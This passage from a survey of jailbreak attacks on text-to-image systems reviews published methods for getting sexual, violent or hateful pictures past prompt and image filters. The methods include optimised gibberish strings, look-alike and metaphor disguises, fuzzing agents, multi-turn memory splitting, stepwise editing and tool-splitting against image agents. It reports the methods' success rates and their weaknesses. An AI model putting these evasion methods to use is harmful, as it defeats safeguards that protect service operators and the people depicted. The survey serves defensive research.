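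They tested 150 prompts on six systems, each pairing one of two prompt filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, SDXL and 3.5). One filter was a small classifier built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the other was ShieldGemma, a language-model filter from Google. They used two image classifiers, MHSC and Q16, to identify violations. Counting a prompt as successful if any of four pictures was a violation, the average attack success rate was 29.2% with MHSC and 33.3% with Q16. With one picture per prompt, the rates were 23.6% and 26.0%.

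The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected by the classifier show where each attack failed. The table reports results for one picture per prompt, with MHSC as the judge.

| Attack | Passed the filter | Also produced a violation |
|---|---|---|
| FGD-Jail | 75.33% (113 prompts) | 42.67% (64 prompts) |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.33% (50 prompts) | 13.33% (20 prompts) |
| MMA-Diffusion | 2.67% (4 prompts) | 2.67% (4 prompts) |

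The filter, a classifier, blocked 37 of FGD-Jail's 150 prompts, and another 49 produced pictures that were not violations. It blocked 100 of SneakyPrompt's prompts, and another 30 produced pictures that were not violations. MMA-Diffusion's strings kept their meaning for the encoder they had been written for, but the filter blocked nearly all of them (146). All those that passed produced violations.

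This is roughly what one would expect from an earlier test. *DiffGuard* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite for their classifier, tested ten versions of such a filter on MMA-Diffusion's prompts. Nine missed less than 3% of them and the other missed 10%. The published strings often contain words that are related to the prohibited subject but not on MMA-Diffusion's list, which may be enough for a classifier to recognise them.

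The comparison favours FGD-Jail in one respect, because its search used a BERT-type classifier similar to the one in the test. SneakyPrompt had received feedback only from Stable Diffusion's image checker, and MMA-Diffusion had avoided only a word list. But both older attacks had developed their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used in the test, which gave them an advantage.

### Unnatural text as a warning sign

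A language model can detect odd strings even if it can't tell what they mean. It assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and a jumble of fragments is very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens s₁, …, s_T, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}))

Ordinary text has a low perplexity and random text a high one, so a service can block prompts above some threshold.

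Perplexity filtering works well against optimised strings. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) measured an average perplexity of 4,736 for prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an older string attack, compared with 505 for a standard set of human-written image prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter for text models detected unreadable attack strings extremely well but did poorly against readable attacks.

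Image prompts are hard to screen for gibberish because many honest users write lists of styles and artists' names instead of sentences. In *Erased but Exploitable*, a gibberish detector flagged 51% of the human-written prompts. A service that blocked every unusual prompt would therefore annoy many customers.

Cleaning a prompt is less restrictive than blocking it, but also less effective. In a test in the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion*, GPT-3.5 removed special characters and non-dictionary words from 1,000 disguised prompts, but 870 still produced prohibited pictures. The remaining ordinary words evidently carried most of the meaning.

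A language-model filter also doesn't necessarily treat odd text as suspicious. In the FGD-Jail experiment, ShieldGemma let through 32% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, compared with 2.67% for the much smaller classifier. SneakyPrompt's prompts passed about a third of the time with either filter. ShieldGemma was stricter than the classifier with FGD-Jail's prompts, letting through 49.33% compared with 75.33%. ShieldGemma assesses whether a text breaks content rules, and an unreadable string may not clearly break any. A service can easily use a language model to detect odd strings, but it has to check for unnatural text as well as harmful meaning.

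Attackers have responded by making their prompts more natural. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, trained a language model to extend harmless prompts with readable text that leads to prohibited pictures. Their search subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the similarity score:

maximise similarity(x′) − λ · improbability(x′)

Here λ sets the weight given to readability, and the program also penalises words from a banned list. Perplexity filtering works poorly against fluent disguises like these. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested perplexity thresholds on its own readable attack prompts. At a threshold of 1,000, the filter missed more than 80% of them, and at 400 it flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones.

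Optimised strings still work well where nothing checks for unnatural text. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) compared several attacks across a range of safety checkers and found that optimisation-based attacks, including MMA-Diffusion, had the highest success rates. The best averaged 86.56% with four pictures per prompt, while the best method without optimisation reached 71.50%.

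### Why prompts transfer poorly

A search on a substitute encoder or filter exploits peculiarities that the target may not share. MMA-Diffusion's results on three versions of Stable Diffusion, each behind the ShieldGemma filter, show this for encoders. The filter's decisions don't depend on the generator, so the same 48 of 150 prompts reached all three versions. With one picture per prompt and MHSC as the judge, 45 of the 48 produced a violation on version 1.5, for which the attack had optimised them, but only 19 did on SDXL and 11 on version 3.5. Both newer generators use additional text encoders, which the attack had not optimised for.

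The drop was smaller in MMA-Diffusion's own tests, from 67.5% on version 1.5 to 44.8% on SDXL. Yang, Gao and colleagues considered this good transfer and attributed it to encoders learning similar representations from similar data. That explanation is plausible for CLIP-type encoders, but it gives less reason to expect transfer to a target that uses a multimodal language model.

Readable prompts seem to transfer better, since any competent generator should interpret ordinary language similarly. PGJ, an attack that rewrites requests in plain words, produced 22 violations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16 on SDXL and 19 on version 3.5 in the same experiment. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that prompts developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, another openly available generator.

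Filters raise the same problem. A search stops once the substitute filter accepts a prompt, and that prompt may be only just acceptable to it. Li and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their search with only one of the two substitute filters:

| Filter used in the search | Passed the classifier | Passed ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 80.00% | 10.67% |
| Language model only | 66.00% | 43.33% |
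| Both | 75.33% | 49.33% |

Prompts developed on the classifier alone did very well against another classifier but very badly against ShieldGemma. Altered characters probably explain much of this difference, since they exploit a weakness of BERT's tokeniser. Transfer in the other direction worked better, with prompts developed on the language model alone passing the classifier two times out of three.

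Using both substitutes made the attack more consistent but hardly more successful overall. With four pictures per prompt, its success rate averaged 29.2% across the six systems, as measured by MHSC, compared with 29.7% for the language model alone. An attacker who can use only one substitute would therefore do better with a language model.

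## Harmless-sounding descriptions of prohibited pictures

A disguised request can also use only ordinary words. The user describes something innocent that looks like the prohibited thing, or presents the prohibited thing as art, teaching material or metaphor. A check for gibberish doesn't catch such prompts, but a description vague enough to pass a filter may no longer produce the prohibited picture.

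### Things that look alike

Nobody would confuse the words "watermelon juice" and "red paint", but in a picture of a cup it may be impossible to tell which one the cup contains. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, turned this kind of ambiguity into an attack called PGJ. A language model finds the sensitive words in a prompt and replaces each with a phrase for something harmless that looks similar. Let P stand for how a thing looks, S for what the words mean, and Sim for similarity, which is at most 1. A phrase θ is a good substitute for a sensitive word δ if

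Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1

Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1

Most disguises depend on the generator recognising the hidden meaning, but a look-alike can work even if the generator takes the prompt literally. The generator draws the harmless thing, and the viewer mistakes it for the prohibited one. A service can't just add the substitutes to its list of blocked words, because that would also block people who want a picture of someone drinking watermelon juice.

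No formula captures how things look to people, so the researchers relied on what language models have learned about colours and shapes. For "violent", the model first suggested "violet", which is similar only in spelling, so the researchers had to explain what they meant by visual similarity.

PGJ never queries the target model and takes about 5.5 seconds per prompt, compared with about 30 minutes for MMA-Diffusion. Huang and colleagues tested it with 100 prompts on DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, SDXL and three Chinese services. The average success rate was 91.5%, ranging from 72% on DALL·E 3 to 100% on SDXL and Tencent's Hunyuan. These are bypass rates, because the researchers counted every prompt that got past the safeguards as a success. The SDXL result means little, because all five attacks in the comparison scored 100% on that model.

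In a larger test of 1,000 prompts, sexual content was the hardest category for PGJ on OpenAI's systems. The bypass rate was 57% on DALL·E 2 and 60.5% on DALL·E 3, compared with 98% and 78% for violence. This is probably because many harmless things look like blood, but very few look like a naked body.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to identify harmful prompts. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten ones.

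Two later studies found PGJ less effective on DALL·E 3. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreaking Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 55% of 40 PGJ prompts produced a picture, and 43% or 45% produced a violation, depending on the judge. In *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), only 7.05% of PGJ's prompts passed the text filter. Even with eight pictures per prompt, the attack success rate was 2.13%.

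The choice of prompts probably explains much of this difference. Zheng and colleagues used a fairly small language model to disguise 200 explicit prompts written by real users. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write their prompts, in five categories that included discrimination and privacy. Requests in those two categories are often worded mildly enough to pass without much disguise.

### Metaphor and artistic settings

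Zhang and colleagues' own attack, MJA, is based on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes something without using its name or the most obvious related words. A player might describe an aeroplane as a flying steel giant full of people. In MJA, a language model writes the description and the generator has to infer what the metaphor refers to, which demands more of it than a look-alike does.

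MJA uses three language-model agents to write prompts. One proposes metaphors, another proposes artistic settings that make each metaphor easier to interpret, and the third combines them into prompts. The attack tries a few of these on the target model and scores the results. It fits a statistical model to predict how well the remaining prompts would do, then tries the most promising one.

The researchers tested MJA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 15 defences, using 100 prompts in each of four categories. The average bypass rate was 98%. The attack success rate was 76% when measured by image detectors and 79% when measured by a multimodal language model.

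The bypass rate slightly overstates the attack's success. Seven of the defences were concept-erasure methods, which never refuse a prompt, so every prompt counted as a bypass. For the eight filter-based defences, the average bypass rate was about 95%. The defence that blocked the most prompts was a list of 1,419 words. It stopped 16%, but it also contained fairly neutral words and would have blocked many honest requests.

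On DALL·E 3, MJA had a bypass rate of 95% on 40 prompts and needed about seven queries per success. The detectors counted 63% as successful, and the multimodal judge counted 78%. SneakyPrompt, the next-best attack, had a bypass rate of 73% and needed about 28 queries.

Most of MJA's success did not depend on metaphors. In a test against a combined text and image filter, the researchers had the language model disguise prompts directly, with no metaphor or artistic setting, and still had a 62% success rate according to the detectors. Adding a metaphor raised the rate to 67%, an artistic setting to 71%, and both to 79%. The setting helped more than the metaphor, perhaps because it specifies the kind of scene to draw.

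### Disguises that anyone can write

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, published in April 2026, examined disguises that a person can write without any software. It sorted them into five types:

- Artistic reframing presents the subject as a work of art or a new version of one.
- Material substitution presents it as an object made of some material, as a sculpture is.
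- Pseudo-educational framing makes the request resemble medical or teaching material.
- Lifestyle framing surrounds the sensitive part with a long description of fashion or a subculture.
- Ambiguous action adds a threatening detail and gives it an innocent explanation.

In the last type, the innocent explanation may get the prompt past a filter, but the explanation doesn't appear in the picture, so the viewer sees only the threatening detail.

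The researchers made 150 attempts with each type on four commercial systems. The table shows the success rates they reported.

| Type of disguise | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 71.33% | 74.00% | 73.67% | 69.33% |
| Artistic reframing | 62.00% | 66.67% | 69.33% | 59.67% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.33% | 62.33% | 63.00% | 58.67% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 50.00% | 54.67% | 56.67% | 52.00% |
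| Lifestyle framing | 50.67% | 49.33% | 54.00% | 51.33% |

The paper's headline figure is slightly higher, at 74.47%, but it comes from an early version of Stable Diffusion rather than a commercial service. It is the result for material substitution with four pictures per prompt, using one of three automatic judges. With one picture per prompt, the figure from the same judge was 54.95%.

The commercial results are best treated as rough estimates. The researchers judged the pictures using existing safety checkers and their own inspection, but did not explain how they combined the two. Four of the 20 rates in the table are impossible with 150 attempts (62.33%, for example, would be 93.5 successes). The study also gives no matching rates for undisguised requests, so it is unclear how much the disguises helped.

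A picture of a nude statue is a less clear violation than a realistic picture of a nude person, and some services may deliberately allow nude statues. A lenient judge would therefore inflate the high rate for material substitution more than the other rates. The study is stronger evidence that these simple disguises often produce a picture than that the picture is seriously harmful.

### The preservation-evasion dilemma

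*From Explicit-to-Implicit* (2026) calls the conflict between passing the prompt filter and keeping the harmful meaning the preservation-evasion dilemma.

Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. Their attack, JANUS, starts with a harmful prompt and a clean version of it with the explicit words removed. It builds a probability distribution around each, so that it can generate many prompts similar to one or the other, and mixes the two distributions:

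p = α · N_harmful + (1 − α) · N_clean

Prompts come entirely from the clean distribution at α = 0 and entirely from the harmful one at α = 1. At low values of α, prompts tended to pass the filters more often, but the pictures were less explicit. At α = 1, the text filter caught far more prompts. No fixed value was best for both passing the filters and producing explicit pictures. JANUS did better by learning α from the target's responses, presumably because the best mixture differs from prompt to prompt.

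*From Explicit-to-Implicit* presents E2I, an attack designed to keep more of the original meaning. It identifies who does what to whom, with what and where, and rewrites only the parts that a filter would flag. A language model then checks that a reader could still work out the original event, and revises the text if not. The paper compares E2I with older attacks on 500 prompts and three generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image).

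| Attack | Passed the text filters | Original meaning recoverable from the prompt | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2I | 86.4% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| DACA | 75.1% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| PGJ | 72.9% | 37.0% | 64.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 60.0% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.2% | 15.1% | 64.1% |

Nearly three quarters of PGJ's prompts passed, but only about a third kept the original meaning. E2I did much better on both measures, but it was hardly better at preserving meaning or producing harmful pictures than DACA, an older attack that describes the elements of a scene separately.

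The values in the last column are surprisingly similar. They evidently leave out the text filters, since SneakyPrompt produced harmful pictures nearly twice as often as it passed the filters. MMA-Diffusion's strings are unreadable to a person, which explains its score of 1%, but the generators still drew something harmful from two thirds of them. A disguised request can therefore lose the specific event that the user asked for and still produce a prohibited picture. That is a success only if the study counts any harmful picture, not just the one requested.

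Disguised prompts can produce more harmful pictures without being blocked much more often. The E2I researchers built up a disguised scene from parts that the filter didn't flag individually but that were harmful in combination. As they added parts, the share of prompts that passed the filter fell only from 92.6% to 88.3%, while people's ratings of how harmful the pictures were rose from 1.49 to 3.94 on a scale of 1 to 5.

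The dilemma is worse for sexual content. In a larger test with 3,000 prompts, E2I kept the meaning of 87% of the violent prompts but only 52% of the sexual ones, as scored by a language model. Human judges found a smaller gap, 81% against 70%. The researchers attribute the gap to the heavier rewording that sexual prompts need to pass, which makes them more ambiguous.

As with MJA, a language model got most of these results without the elaborate procedure. When the researchers had it write an implicit version of each prompt, 85.4% of the rewrites passed the text filters and 67.6% kept their meaning. The full method raised these figures to 89.2% and 74.7%.

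### A language model trained to write disguises

PGJ's language model gets no feedback on whether its disguises work. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptTune, an attack that trains its language model on such feedback. A small open model first rewrites each harmful prompt in two ways. The researchers give both rewrites to a generator with safeguards and use CLIP to compare any resulting pictures with the original prompt. If at least one rewrite produces a sufficiently similar picture, they keep the pair and mark the better rewrite as preferred. They then train the language model to favour the preferred rewrites, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation.

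Once trained, the model disguises a new prompt in one attempt without contacting the target generator. The paper therefore calls the attack query-free, but the training used 66,000 harmful prompts and SDXL-Turbo's responses to rewrites of them. SDXL-Turbo is an openly available generator, so the model's prompts might work poorly on a commercial service.

Training the model helped most against a text classifier, raising the share of disguised prompts that passed from 23–29% to 70–83%, depending on which of three prompt collections they came from. Nearly all of the trained model's prompts passed a word list, and 66–85% passed an image filter. These are bypass rates. All the test prompts were sexual, and the researchers did not test a commercial service.

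There was a trade-off between evasion and preservation here too. More aggressive training raised the bypass rate from 71% to 92% on one collection, but the pictures became less like those the original prompts would have produced.

PromptTune's prompts can also serve as a starting point for other attacks. When SneakyPrompt began its search from them, its success rate against the text classifier rose from 46–88% to 96–98%, and it needed two to four queries on average instead of six to eleven.

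### Agents that mutate and score prompts

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) presents JailFuzzer, an attack based on a software-testing method called fuzz testing. In fuzz testing, a program feeds many altered inputs to another program and looks for ones that make it misbehave. JailFuzzer does this with prompts and uses two agents to make the changes less random.

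The first agent, a vision-language model, checks whether the target blocked the prompt or produced the wrong picture. It then reviews similar prompts that worked earlier and writes several new versions. The second agent, a language model given examples of prompts the target accepted and rejected, imitates the filter, scores the new versions and sends only the best one to the target. Both agents keep a memory of earlier attempts, so an attack on one prompt can help with the next.

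JailFuzzer succeeded every time against most filters on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with an average of 4.6 queries. Against a text classifier, it succeeded 82–90% of the time, with an average of 12.6 queries. Its success rate on DALL·E 3 was 80% or 82%, depending on which vision-language model it used, with about 15 queries.

Dong and colleagues used CLIP to judge these results, as in the original SneakyPrompt experiments. A prompt counted as a success if the picture was similar enough to the original request, whether or not it was clearly a violation. When they raised the required similarity from the lowest of five levels to the highest, the success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 100% to 91%, and the average number of queries rose from 4 to 23.

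Without memory, the attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 100% to 82%, and it needed 12 queries instead of 7. A perplexity filter had almost no effect because the attack's prompts were fluent. The attack still succeeded every time and needed less than one extra query on average.

Refusal training in the language model that writes the disguises is not much of an obstacle either. Dong and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because its safeguards stopped it from processing sensitive content, but a weaker open model was enough. MJA used an open model whose refusal training had been removed.

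### Optimising a mixture of prompts

JANUS shows that an automatic attack doesn't need a language model. It samples prompts from the mixture described above and sends them to the target. The reward is zero if the safeguards block the prompt or the picture. Otherwise, it is an image detector's score for how explicit the picture is. JANUS adjusts α using these rewards and a term that encourages variety. Since it samples individual tokens instead of writing sentences, its prompts may be less natural than those of the other attacks in this section.

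The reward matches the attacker's aim more closely than CLIP similarity does. Zheng and colleagues point out that CLIP can give a high score to a picture of a clothed person when the prompt asked for a naked one.

JANUS's reported success rates are much lower than JailFuzzer's, even though its tests allowed eight pictures per prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a text and an image filter, 43.15% of JANUS's prompts succeeded, compared with 25.30% for the best older attack. With one picture per prompt, JANUS's rate was 12.40%. On Midjourney, its rate with eight pictures was 2.59%. The main result for DALL·E 3 was 3.39%, though a later experiment in the paper gives 1.39% for the full method.

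### Working out what the target's defences are

The attack that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, published in July 2026 tries to learn more from each failure. A refusal in words suggests that a prompt filter objected, while a black or blurred picture suggests that an image checker did. The attack, called MIND, distinguishes five outcomes:

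- the service refuses in words;
- the service blocks the finished picture;
- the picture is harmless because the system toned down the request;
- the picture is prohibited but doesn't match the request;
- the picture is prohibited and matches the request.

MIND uses these outcomes to build a profile of the target, which estimates how strict it is, whether it relies more on checking text or pictures, and which concepts trigger its filters. A language model then revises the prompts using the profile and strategies that worked against targets with similar profiles. Villa and colleagues did something similar by hand when they used response times to work out where DALL·E's filters were.

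The researchers tested MIND on 95 sexual prompts in 16 settings. Twelve were defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other four were separate systems. MIND's average success rate was 71.45% or 72.04%, depending on which language model wrote the prompts, compared with 47.44% for the best older attack. An image detector judged whether each picture contained nudity.

MIND succeeded with every prompt against some single filters, but with only 24% or 19% of prompts when the researchers combined a text filter, an image filter and a method that steers the generator away from sexual content. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model, its success rate with the better of the two language models was 70.52%, or 57.89% when the picture also had to match the original request.

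Another experiment suggests that the different kinds of refusal help the attacker. The researchers replaced the five outcomes with simpler pass-or-fail signals and repeated the attack on SDXL. The success rate fell from 97.89% to 84.21%, and the average number of queries rose from 14 to 23. A service that responded to every blocked request in the same way would therefore probably slow this attack but not stop it.

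### Comparing the attacks

The attacks differ in how much contact they need with the target and in what they count as a success.

| Attack | Contact with the target | Target | Reported rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | None | DALL·E 3 | 72% | The prompt passed |
| MJA | About 7 queries per success | DALL·E 3 | 63% or 78% | A detector or multimodal judge found a violation |
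| PromptTune | Many queries in training, then none | SDXL-Turbo with a text classifier | 70–83% | The prompt passed |
| JailFuzzer | About 15 queries per prompt | DALL·E 3 | 80% or 82% | The picture was similar to the request |
| JANUS | Repeated queries | DALL·E 3 | 3.39% | A detector found a violation in at least one of eight pictures |
| MIND | Repeated queries (about 14 on SDXL) | Gemini 3 Pro | 61% or 71% | A detector found nudity |

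The quality of the attacks alone can't explain the large gap between JailFuzzer and JANUS on DALL·E 3. JANUS started from more explicit prompts and used a stricter judge, and OpenAI may have changed the filters between the two experiments.

Attacks also tend to do worse when other researchers test them. Against a text classifier on Stable Diffusion, MJA succeeded with 74% of sexual prompts in its original study but with 24% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. JailFuzzer's rate fell from 88% to 28%. This is partly because Yang and colleagues chose prompts that were especially likely to produce nudity and required the detector to find exposed body parts. Researchers who present a new attack also have less reason to make the older ones perform well.

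MMA-Diffusion was the best older attack in that comparison, averaging 47.44%, while the fluent attacks JailFuzzer and MJA averaged 21.12% and 12.57%. This fits the preservation-evasion dilemma, since MMA-Diffusion's strings stay close to the explicit meaning and fluent descriptions often drift away from it. But none of the 16 settings included a perplexity filter, which would probably have blocked most of MMA-Diffusion's successful prompts. Their average perplexity was about 5,400, compared with 64 for MJA's.

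## Splitting a harmful request into harmless parts

A scene can be harmful even if every element in it is harmless. A safeguard that checks the elements one at a time may approve all of them, and the harm appears only when the generator draws them together.

*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, which presents an attack of this kind, explains the idea with a simple model. Let M be the harmfulness of the whole request and ω the level above which a filter blocks a message. If a user divides the request into N parts and the harm divides evenly, each part has a harmfulness of M/N. Every part passes if

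M/N < ω, or equivalently N > M/ω

For example, a request with a harmfulness of 0.9 would need five parts to get past a filter that blocks anything above 0.2, if its harm were divided evenly. Real requests don't divide evenly. A single word may carry most of the harm, and splitting a request into many parts may lose the intended scene.

An attacker can put the parts in one prompt, spread them over several turns of a conversation, or place them in the instructions that an AI agent sends to different image tools. With a single prompt, the filter receives all the parts but has to infer what they would depict together. In a conversation, a filter that checks only the latest message never checks them all together. With an agent, each tool may receive only the instruction for its own step.

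### Parts within one prompt

*Divide-and-Conquer Attack* (Deng and Chen, 2023) introduced DACA, in which a language model lists the elements of the prohibited picture, such as the people, their clothes, actions and belongings, and the background. The model describes each element by its appearance and joins the descriptions into a new prompt. If one person is doing something to another, the model describes the two people separately, so that no sentence states what is happening between them. For a copyrighted cartoon character, it only has to describe the face and body without giving the name.

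The researchers tested DACA on DALL·E 3 with 40 requests that the system had refused. Ten involved discrimination, ten violence or crime, ten copyrighted characters and ten the styles of particular artists. Six language models each rewrote every request ten times, producing 2,400 prompts. On average, 82.1% passed the safeguards, with pass rates ranging from 75.5% for the smallest language model to 95.5% for GPT-4. About 90% of the prompts for copyrighted characters and artists' styles passed, compared with about 74% of the others.

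Far fewer prompts produced what the original request had asked for. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves, leaving out the artists' styles, and judged that 10–30% of attempts gave a harmful result, depending on the language model. They then took the prompts whose pictures had best matched the original requests and sent each ten more times. About 93% of these attempts passed. The researchers judged 30–39% of the results harmful, while GPT-4 judged 41–54% harmful.

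A later version of the paper, *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, dropped the copyright requests and used 100 others about violence, gore, crime, discrimination and sex. The bypass rate on DALL·E 3 was lower (46.8% to 76.6%), and sexual requests were the hardest to disguise (23–45%). On Midjourney, the bypass rate was 64% in a small test of 25 prompts with four pictures each. This version used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to the requests, but did not report what share of the pictures were harmful.

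DACA doesn't contact the target model while writing a prompt. Each prompt written by GPT-4 cost about 3.5 cents. A newer attack, *CollageAttack* (2026), also uses a single prompt, but divides the meaning among the scene, several short pieces of text within it and the positions of those pieces.

### Editing a picture step by step

Many services let users edit the pictures they generate. In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this feature to request a harmless picture and then change it into a prohibited one over several messages. The user can leave something out and add it later, add something and then delete it, or replace something and then change it back. The edits can apply to words, single letters or objects in the picture.

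The researchers collected 150 requests in nine categories that GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had all refused. A language model split these into 1,070 sequences, mostly of two steps, which the researchers checked by hand and entered on the services' public websites. Three people judged the results by majority vote, and GPT-4 judged them separately.

| Service | Success rate, GPT-4 as judge | Success rate, human judges |
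|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4V | 51.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 31.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The two kinds of judge agreed closely, but most of the pictures were written slogans, which are easy to judge. Only 19.3% of the sequences worked purely with images. Success with image edits ranged from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o. The study therefore provides much better evidence about offensive text than about violent or sexual scenes, and all four models are now old.

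Adding something and then deleting it worked slightly better than the other two patterns (49% on average, compared with 44% and 45%). Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the edit usually mentions only a harmless word. They also extended 50 failed sequences to between three and five steps, and the success rate kept rising with the number of steps, as the simple model predicts.

In a sample of 50 requests, the editing attack succeeded on 60% to 86%, while none of five simple tricks borrowed from chatbot jailbreaks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, succeeded on more than 14%. This comparison probably overstates the editing attack's advantage, because it had about seven edit sequences per request on average and so had more chances to succeed.

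### Building up a request in memory

A chat service needs some memory of earlier turns to understand a message such as "make the sky darker". It may keep the whole conversation, write a running summary, or retrieve the earlier messages most relevant to the new one. The generator then receives a prompt based on this memory. If the filter checks only the newest message, the generator can receive a request that was never checked as a whole. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025), a study of simple attacks on chatbots and image generators, found that moderation largely ignored earlier turns.

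Inception, the attack in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, splits a sentence by its grammar, sending the main clause first and the descriptive phrases afterwards. If the service blocks a piece, a language model expands it into a longer description, which Inception then splits in the same way. This continues until every piece passes or Inception reaches its query limit.

Most image generators' APIs don't remember earlier requests, so the researchers built a chat system, VisionFlow, to test the attack. In the main experiment, VisionFlow used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with OpenAI's text and image moderation tools, and GPT-4o judged the pictures. Inception succeeded with 32.3% of the 100 requests from the DACA paper and 28.7% of another 30, and needed 10 to 12 queries on average. The best older attacks were SneakyPrompt on the first set, with 12.3%, and DACA on the second, with 16.7%.

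The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with their own. It identified 93.7% of the unsafe pictures and labelled no safe ones as unsafe. But they had left out every picture on which the three of them disagreed, so GPT-4o's accuracy on borderline pictures is unknown.

Splitting accounted for much of the attack's success. When a language model rewrote each request as a whole, the success rate on the 30 requests fell from 28.7% to 16.7%. When the program dropped blocked pieces, the rate fell to 19.0%, because those pieces were often the core of the request.

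An attack designed for chatbots did much worse, succeeding about 5% of the time. Such attacks usually surround a harmful question with a story that makes it seem acceptable. A chatbot can treat the story as background and still answer the question, but an image generator draws the story too, which obscures the prohibited content.

Better memory can also make the attack easier, because it helps the system retain every part of a harmful request as well as an honest one. Reused sequences succeeded 18–19% of the time when the system retrieved only a few relevant messages, compared with 21–28% when it kept the whole conversation or a summary.

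The researchers then tested the sequences developed on VisionFlow against three commercial services. Compared with 18.7% to 27.3% for SneakyPrompt, the sequences succeeded 48.0% of the time on ChatGPT, 52.3% on Gemini and 56.7% on Grok. These success rates are higher than those in the laboratory, perhaps because the sequences had already been through OpenAI's filters once. The paper lists ChatGPT's image generator as DALL·E 3, but the chat model was GPT-5, and by then OpenAI had added a newer generator to ChatGPT, which the test may have used instead.

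The conversation in these attacks ends with one prohibited picture. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a user requests a picture story one panel at a time. Each panel can be harmless even though the story is hateful. Newer generators completed more of these stories, probably because they follow instructions better.

### Finishing the picture in another program

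A user can also divide the work between two programs. *ColJailBreak* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a commercial service to draw a safe scene, then added the prohibited content with a separate editor that had no safeguards.

A language model first replaces the sensitive object in the request with harmless objects of a similar shape. The service draws a picture for each replacement. Another program marks the outline of the harmless object, and the editor fills that area with the prohibited one. CLIP then selects the edited picture that best matches the original request.

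The researchers tested GPT-4's image tool and DALL·E 2 with 105 prompts from existing collections and 100 of their own. They used a nudity detector to judge the pictures from the nudity prompts and the Q16 classifier to judge the rest. Success rates ranged from 32% to 80% across categories and prompt sets. The method's advantage over MMA-Diffusion was largest for nudity prompts, where it succeeded 60–72% of the time, compared with 0–4% for MMA-Diffusion.

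These rates mostly reflect how well the editor worked and how the classifiers judged its output. They are weak evidence about the commercial services' safeguards, because the services produced only harmless pictures and their image checkers had nothing to catch. A user could start from an ordinary photograph instead, although the researchers had less success with pictures from the web, which were harder to edit convincingly. Only a safeguard in the editor, or a check by the website where someone posts the result, could catch this form of splitting.

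### Agents that call several tools

Some newer systems use a language model as a planner, which breaks a complicated request into steps and sends each step to a suitable tool, such as one for drawing backgrounds, inserting objects or changing details. The planner may refuse harmful requests and each tool may have its own filter, but typically nothing checks the sequence as a whole.

*OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes itself as the first jailbreak study of such agents. Its attack uses fuzz testing, as JailFuzzer does, but also learns from the agent's choice of tools. A language model first rewrites a request into short clauses that the planner is likely to treat as separate steps. Whenever a prompt succeeds, the program records which tools the agent called and in what order. The language model then suggests which phrases led to which steps, and the program uses these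 suggestions to write and rank new prompts.

The researchers tested three research agents with the same 100 requests from the later DACA paper.

| Agent | Undisguised requests | Starting prompts | After the search | JailFuzzer | Average queries (OrchJail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenArtist | 0% | 5.27% | 72.63% | 63.48% | 12.15 |
| CREA | 0% | 4.67% | 66.27% | 56.10% | 13.73 |
| LayerCraft | 0% | 6.92% | 91.68% | 82.18% | 7.23 |

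Most of the increase came from the search, since rewriting a request into separate steps was rarely enough alone. The importance of the tools is less clear. JailFuzzer doesn't use information about them, yet its success rate came within about ten percentage points of OrchJail's on every agent. DACA, which writes its prompts without any feedback, succeeded 42% to 70% of the time. The agents were vulnerable to ordinary disguises, and using knowledge of their tools made the attack moderately more successful.

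The test for success was also weak, because no person or harm detector checked whether the picture was a violation. A prompt succeeded if the agent didn't refuse and CLIP scored the picture as similar enough to the text. As written, the paper's formula compares the picture with the disguised prompt instead of the original request. If the researchers applied it that way, a harmless picture that matched a harmless-sounding prompt would have counted as a success.

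### Checking the whole request

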